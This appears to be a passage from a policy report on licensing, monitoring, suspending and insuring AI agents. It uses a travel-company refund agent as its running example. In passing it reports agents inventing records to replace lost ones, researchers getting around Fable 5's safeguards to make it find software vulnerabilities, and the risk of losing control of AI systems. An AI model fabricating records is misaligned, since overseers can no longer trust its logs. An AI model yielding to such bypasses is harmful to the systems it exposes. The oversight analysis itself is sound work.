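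The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. All three run businesses that sell or build agents, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

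Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The same distinction applies to the hardship scheme. An authority could reasonably let an agent decide individual claims alone, once tests and a supervised period had shown that it made few mistakes and that people could reverse them. It should not let the agent set the eligibility rules or decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable. But an agent that interprets a vague rule the same way 100,000 times has in effect written a new one, so officials would need to review its interpretations as well as its error rate.

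The public seems to want people to lead when they work with AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, asked people how they would divide 100 tasks between a person and an AI. Respondents rarely wanted the AI to have full control and usually preferred it to assist. Trust in the AI predicted their answers better than the study's other factors, such as task difficulty. The survey is old enough that few respondents could have used an agent like today's, but its results are consistent with the recent British finding that far more people trust AI to compare prices than to place an order.

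Neither survey gave respondents error rates for the agent or the person it would replace. Before licensing the hardship agent, the authority could show a citizens' jury the two versions in the table, along with the existing caseworkers' error rate. The jury should include people who have claimed the payment, since a random sample of taxpayers might contain none.

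## Monitoring, renewal, suspension and liability after a licence is granted

The error rates that a jury or licensing body sees come from testing one version of an agent on cases from one period. Developers then update models, deployers add tools and rewrite instructions, and customers start asking for different things. Fraudsters may also find a trick that no examiner tried.

An agent's behaviour might also shift over long use, even if nobody changes the agent. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that this could affect nearly half of long-running agents that work in groups and reduce task success by 42 percent. These figures come from a simulation, so they are a reason to check for the problem but not an estimate of how common it is.

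Suppose a travel company has a licence for an agent that answers questions about bookings and drafts refunds for staff to approve. Six months later, the company wants to connect the agent to a payments tool so that it can pay refunds of up to £100 without approval. The model is the same, but a misread date could now send money to the wrong customer before anyone notices.

### Which changes need a new test

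When a new tool or setting invalidates an autonomy certificate, Feng and colleagues would let the assessors renew it faster if the update is minor. They don't define "minor", so almost every update could prompt a dispute.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the business suspends its agent whenever the provider releases a new version of the model, and reinstates it only if it passes another test. This would catch changes that the business didn't make and might not have noticed. But if the provider updated its model every month, the travel company would have to suspend its agent every month. It could avoid the interruption by keeping the old version running until the new one passed, provided the old version had no urgent security flaw.

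The FDA lets manufacturers of medical AI get some changes authorised in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

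The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of changes, and each must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one is generally illegal.

Applied to the travel company's agent, the two approaches would work roughly like this:

| Change | Feng and colleagues' renewal | A plan like the FDA's |
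|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Renewal, faster if assessors consider the update minor | No new application if the plan lists the change and the agent passes the agreed tests |
| First connection to a payments tool | Renewal with a new autonomy case | New application, because paying refunds is a different use from drafting them |
| Later rise in the refund limit from £100 to £150 | Renewal, probably fast | No new application if the plan allows it and the agent's record meets the agreed conditions |

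A change plan suits routine updates best. A scan reader still does one narrow task after retraining, but a new language model may behave differently in ways nobody thought to put in the plan. The licensing body could require a broad set of tests for every new model and keep some of the test cases secret.

It could also measure how much an update changes the agent's decisions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic:

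*D* = Pr(*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*))

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the outcome a version reaches, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If the travel company replays 2,000 old requests and 60 end differently, *D* is 3 percent. Staff can read those 60 cases, since some of the changes may be improvements.

Part of the difference may be chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) therefore compares the change between models with the variation between repeated runs of one model. If repeated runs of the old version differed on 50 of the 2,000 requests, 60 differences between the old and new versions would be little cause for concern. If repeated runs differed on only five, the update probably caused most of the 60.

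*D* also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions draft a refund but one makes it £30 and the other £300, the statistic records no difference, so the company has to compare the amounts separately.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) suggests a quick comparison of this kind when an agent's set of tools changes, followed by a full evaluation only if the difference passes a threshold. A licence could set the threshold so that the developer doesn't decide which updates are minor. Adding the payments tool should lead straight to a full test, however. The agent would now pay many of the refunds it used to draft, so a large *D* would be expected and wouldn't show whether it paid the right people.

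Small updates can also add up. If each one changes 2 percent of decisions, ten of them could change up to 20 percent without any single update looking serious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with the baseline from its original assessment, and keeping dated snapshots of its tools, memory and rules. An investigator could use the snapshots to find which change caused a fault.

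### Logs, samples and reports

A licensing body can't monitor an agent without identifying it, so each licensed agent needs an identifier linked to the responsible company, the licence and the version now running. A bank could then check that a travel company's agent has permission to pay refunds, and a customer would know where to complain.

Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the Mills Review, says a financial firm's records should include who the customer and the agent were, what authority the agent had at the time, what data and instructions it relied on, what it did, what happened, and whether anyone challenged it. The firm should keep these records where the agent can't alter them, because OpenAI's testers have caught agents inventing records to replace lost ones.

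Detailed logs also contain a lot of private information. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it said the policy caused real problems with customers. A traveller might not notice a missing refund for two months, so a licence would have to specify which records must be kept longer and who may read them.

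Nobody can read every log, so reviewers have to sample. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and, after an update, starts getting one in 200 wrong. If reviewers check a random 5 percent, they will find a wrong refund about once every four days, by which time the agent will have made about 20. If they check half of all refunds for the first few days after an update, they will find two or three a day. They could also check every unusually large refund, but they would still need a random sample to catch faults that nobody expected.

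*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) uses a stricter rule for judging samples, designed to check that agents still use shared terms in the same way. The system samples recent events at set intervals and withdraws certification if the highest plausible error rate exceeds the limit. If the rule were applied to refunds, three wrong ones in a sample of 1,000 would give an observed error rate of 0.3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 0.9 percent. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the agent would lose its permission to pay until a larger sample showed that the highest plausible rate was within the limit. This is harsh on companies with few transactions, but it stops them from keeping a licence by collecting little evidence.

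Companies may also have a reason not to monitor their agents closely. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against a company, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A licence should therefore require logging and sampling, and set a lighter penalty for a fault the company reports promptly than for one an inspector finds.

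Incident reports are most useful if other companies can learn from them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on NASA's for aviation. If the travel company reported that its agent had confused dollars with pounds, other users of the same model could check for the fault before it cost them money.

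### Who can stop an agent

The mildest response to a fault is to take away the permission that makes it dangerous. The travel company's agent could lose the payments tool and go back to drafting refunds. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, calls this a soft stop, in contrast to a hard stop that revokes the agent's identity and authorisations. Several companies have the technical power to make one or the other:

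| Who acts | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company | Its own agent, or one of the agent's tools | The same fault in other companies' agents |
| Bank or payment company | Payments the agent orders | The agent's messages and other actions |
| Model provider | One customer's access, or a model version everywhere it hosts it | Agents that switch to another model |
| Cloud company | The computers the agent runs on | Copies of the agent elsewhere |

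*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that major model and cloud providers have already published procedures for some of these steps, and that Anthropic's policy is to slow a customer's access first, then suspend it, then terminate it.

An agent may also have passed some of its authority to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one agent's authority also cancels the credentials of every agent below it, without needing the agent's cooperation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking an agent's session, unlike removing the agent permanently, may leave its registration and trusted connections in place. This is convenient if the travel company expects to restore the agent next week, but dangerous if an attacker has taken control of it.

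The technical ability to stop an AI system is little use if nobody has the authority to use it. Perez had two AI models independently classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he kept. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. The database may overstate how often nobody stops the system, because people are less likely to report a fault that someone stopped before it did harm.

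He also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained when a system could start again. The EU's AI Act requires businesses to suspend a high-risk system they use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. But the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, or on what evidence.

### When thousands of agents share a model

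Withdrawing a model after release can be disruptive. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

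The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, records that the calls stopped working at 9:59 p.m. He got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8. A business with a licensed agent couldn't simply switch, because changing the model could invalidate the licence. It would need a backup model that the licensing body had already tested, or staff ready to take over.

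The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people but left the same ability available elsewhere. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the bypass might have been an early sign of more serious problems.

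Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the worldwide return of Fable 5 on 1 July.

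A licensing body could often act more narrowly. Suppose 5,000 licensed agents use one model, 300 of them can make payments, and the model has begun to confuse dollars with pounds. Withdrawing the model would also stop the 4,700 agents that can't make payments. Suspending only the travel company's agent would leave 299 others able to make the same mistake. The body could instead order all 300 to stop making payments until each had passed a test for that fault.

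To do this, the body would need an up-to-date list of the model and tools each agent uses, and payment companies willing to enforce the order if a business ignored it. If the model had instead begun breaking into other organisations' systems, removing the payments tool would achieve little, and withdrawing the model everywhere could be justified despite the disruption. The body would then need the legal power to give orders to model providers and cloud companies as well as to licensed businesses, though it still couldn't recall an open-weight model from private computers.

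Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. The travel agent might have cancelled a customer's hotel but not yet paid her refund. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an off switch works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. Once a payment has left the bank, there may be no such state. The business should therefore keep a list of unfinished cases and have staff who can complete them.

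Restoring the agent requires another decision. The company should first test the repair on the cases that failed and on a broader set, in case it has introduced a new fault. The agent could then pay refunds of up to £20, with staff checking each one, before it regained its old limit. The licensing body should have to justify a long suspension. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials could be allowed to suspend an agent on suspicion for a few days, after which they would have to publish evidence that the company could challenge in court.

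### Who pays for the harm

Suspending a licence prevents further harm but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes that legal responsibility should move from the user to the developer as an agent's autonomy rises. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars and uses its own five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the user directs the agent and would be mostly liable. At level 5, the user can do little to intervene, so more of the liability would fall on the developer. "Developer" here covers everyone who built the model or the software around it. These developers would often be jointly responsible, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

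The brief is inconsistent about when responsibility starts to shift away from users. In its summary, the shift starts at level 3, but in its later discussion, users remain mainly responsible up to that level. A court would also have to decide who was really in control, because there is no settled way to measure an agent's autonomy.

One objection is that people may be careless if someone else will pay. A business could give a poorly tested agent its bank details, set it to the highest level and blame the developer for the result. Interface accepts this objection and would leave neither side "fully off the hook". The user would still have to choose, set up and supervise the agent carefully, and the developer would have to provide safeguards and honest information about the agent's performance.

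Interface hopes that heavier liability at level 5 would encourage developers to add useful controls, such as approval before a payment. But a developer could instead add a button that users press without reading, and then argue that the users were in charge. Courts should therefore ask whether a typical user could have caught the mistake. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command would be relevant evidence.

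Interface also considers strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they took reasonable care. It suggests this might suit level 5 agents and perhaps some at level 4. An insurer could pay victims quickly, then recover the money from whichever company was responsible.

Such insurance was at an early stage in 2026. Trout and colleagues report that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning it falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, while others offer specific cover with inconsistent terms. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

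Insurers usually set prices from past claims, which are a poor guide to agents that change every few months. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results as well. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes calculating likely losses from an agent's recorded behaviour, its setting and the customers it could affect. An insurer could then charge the travel company less if its agent had a payment limit and a good record.

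Private certification could supply some of that evidence. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want similar standards for agents. But in July 2026 they were still calling for detailed standards and a system for accrediting auditors, so a certificate didn't yet have a consistent meaning for insurers.

Agents are especially hard to insure because many of them run on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing £1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth £10 million. If they all use one model and fail together, the average is still £10 million a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer will owe £1 billion. Trout and colleagues say three providers' models account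 for over 80 percent of deployments.

### Could liability replace licences?

Liability might be enough for some agents. If the travel agent underpays a refund, the customer can see the mistake, prove the amount and get the money back. A company that has to pay for such mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and its insurer may insist on tests. As long as customers could make small claims easily, a licence would add cost and delay for little benefit.

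Liability works less well when the victim doesn't know that an agent caused the harm. Someone whose job application an agent wrongly rejected may never learn that it did, and may struggle to prove what she lost. Each person's loss can also be too small to sue over. If an agent overcharged a million people by £2 each, few would sue, although the company would have gained £2 million. A regulator that sampled the agent's decisions could find both kinds of harm.

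Compensation is a poor remedy for a death or a permanent injury, so there is a case for testing an agent before it prescribes drugs even if patients can sue. A small company also can't pay for a disaster. If it has £50,000, it loses no more when its agent causes £5 million of damage than when it causes £50,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger loss. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

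Trout and colleagues think the largest risks, such as critical infrastructure collapsing or people losing control of an AI system, would need special arrangements, including government support. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. A court could not recover that much from a developer afterwards.

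A licence doesn't remove the need for liability, because an agent that passes every test will still make some mistakes. If a licence protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to fix faults that the examiner had missed. A court could treat the licence as evidence that the company had taken care at the time of the test, and still ask what the company had changed since then and what its own logs had recorded.
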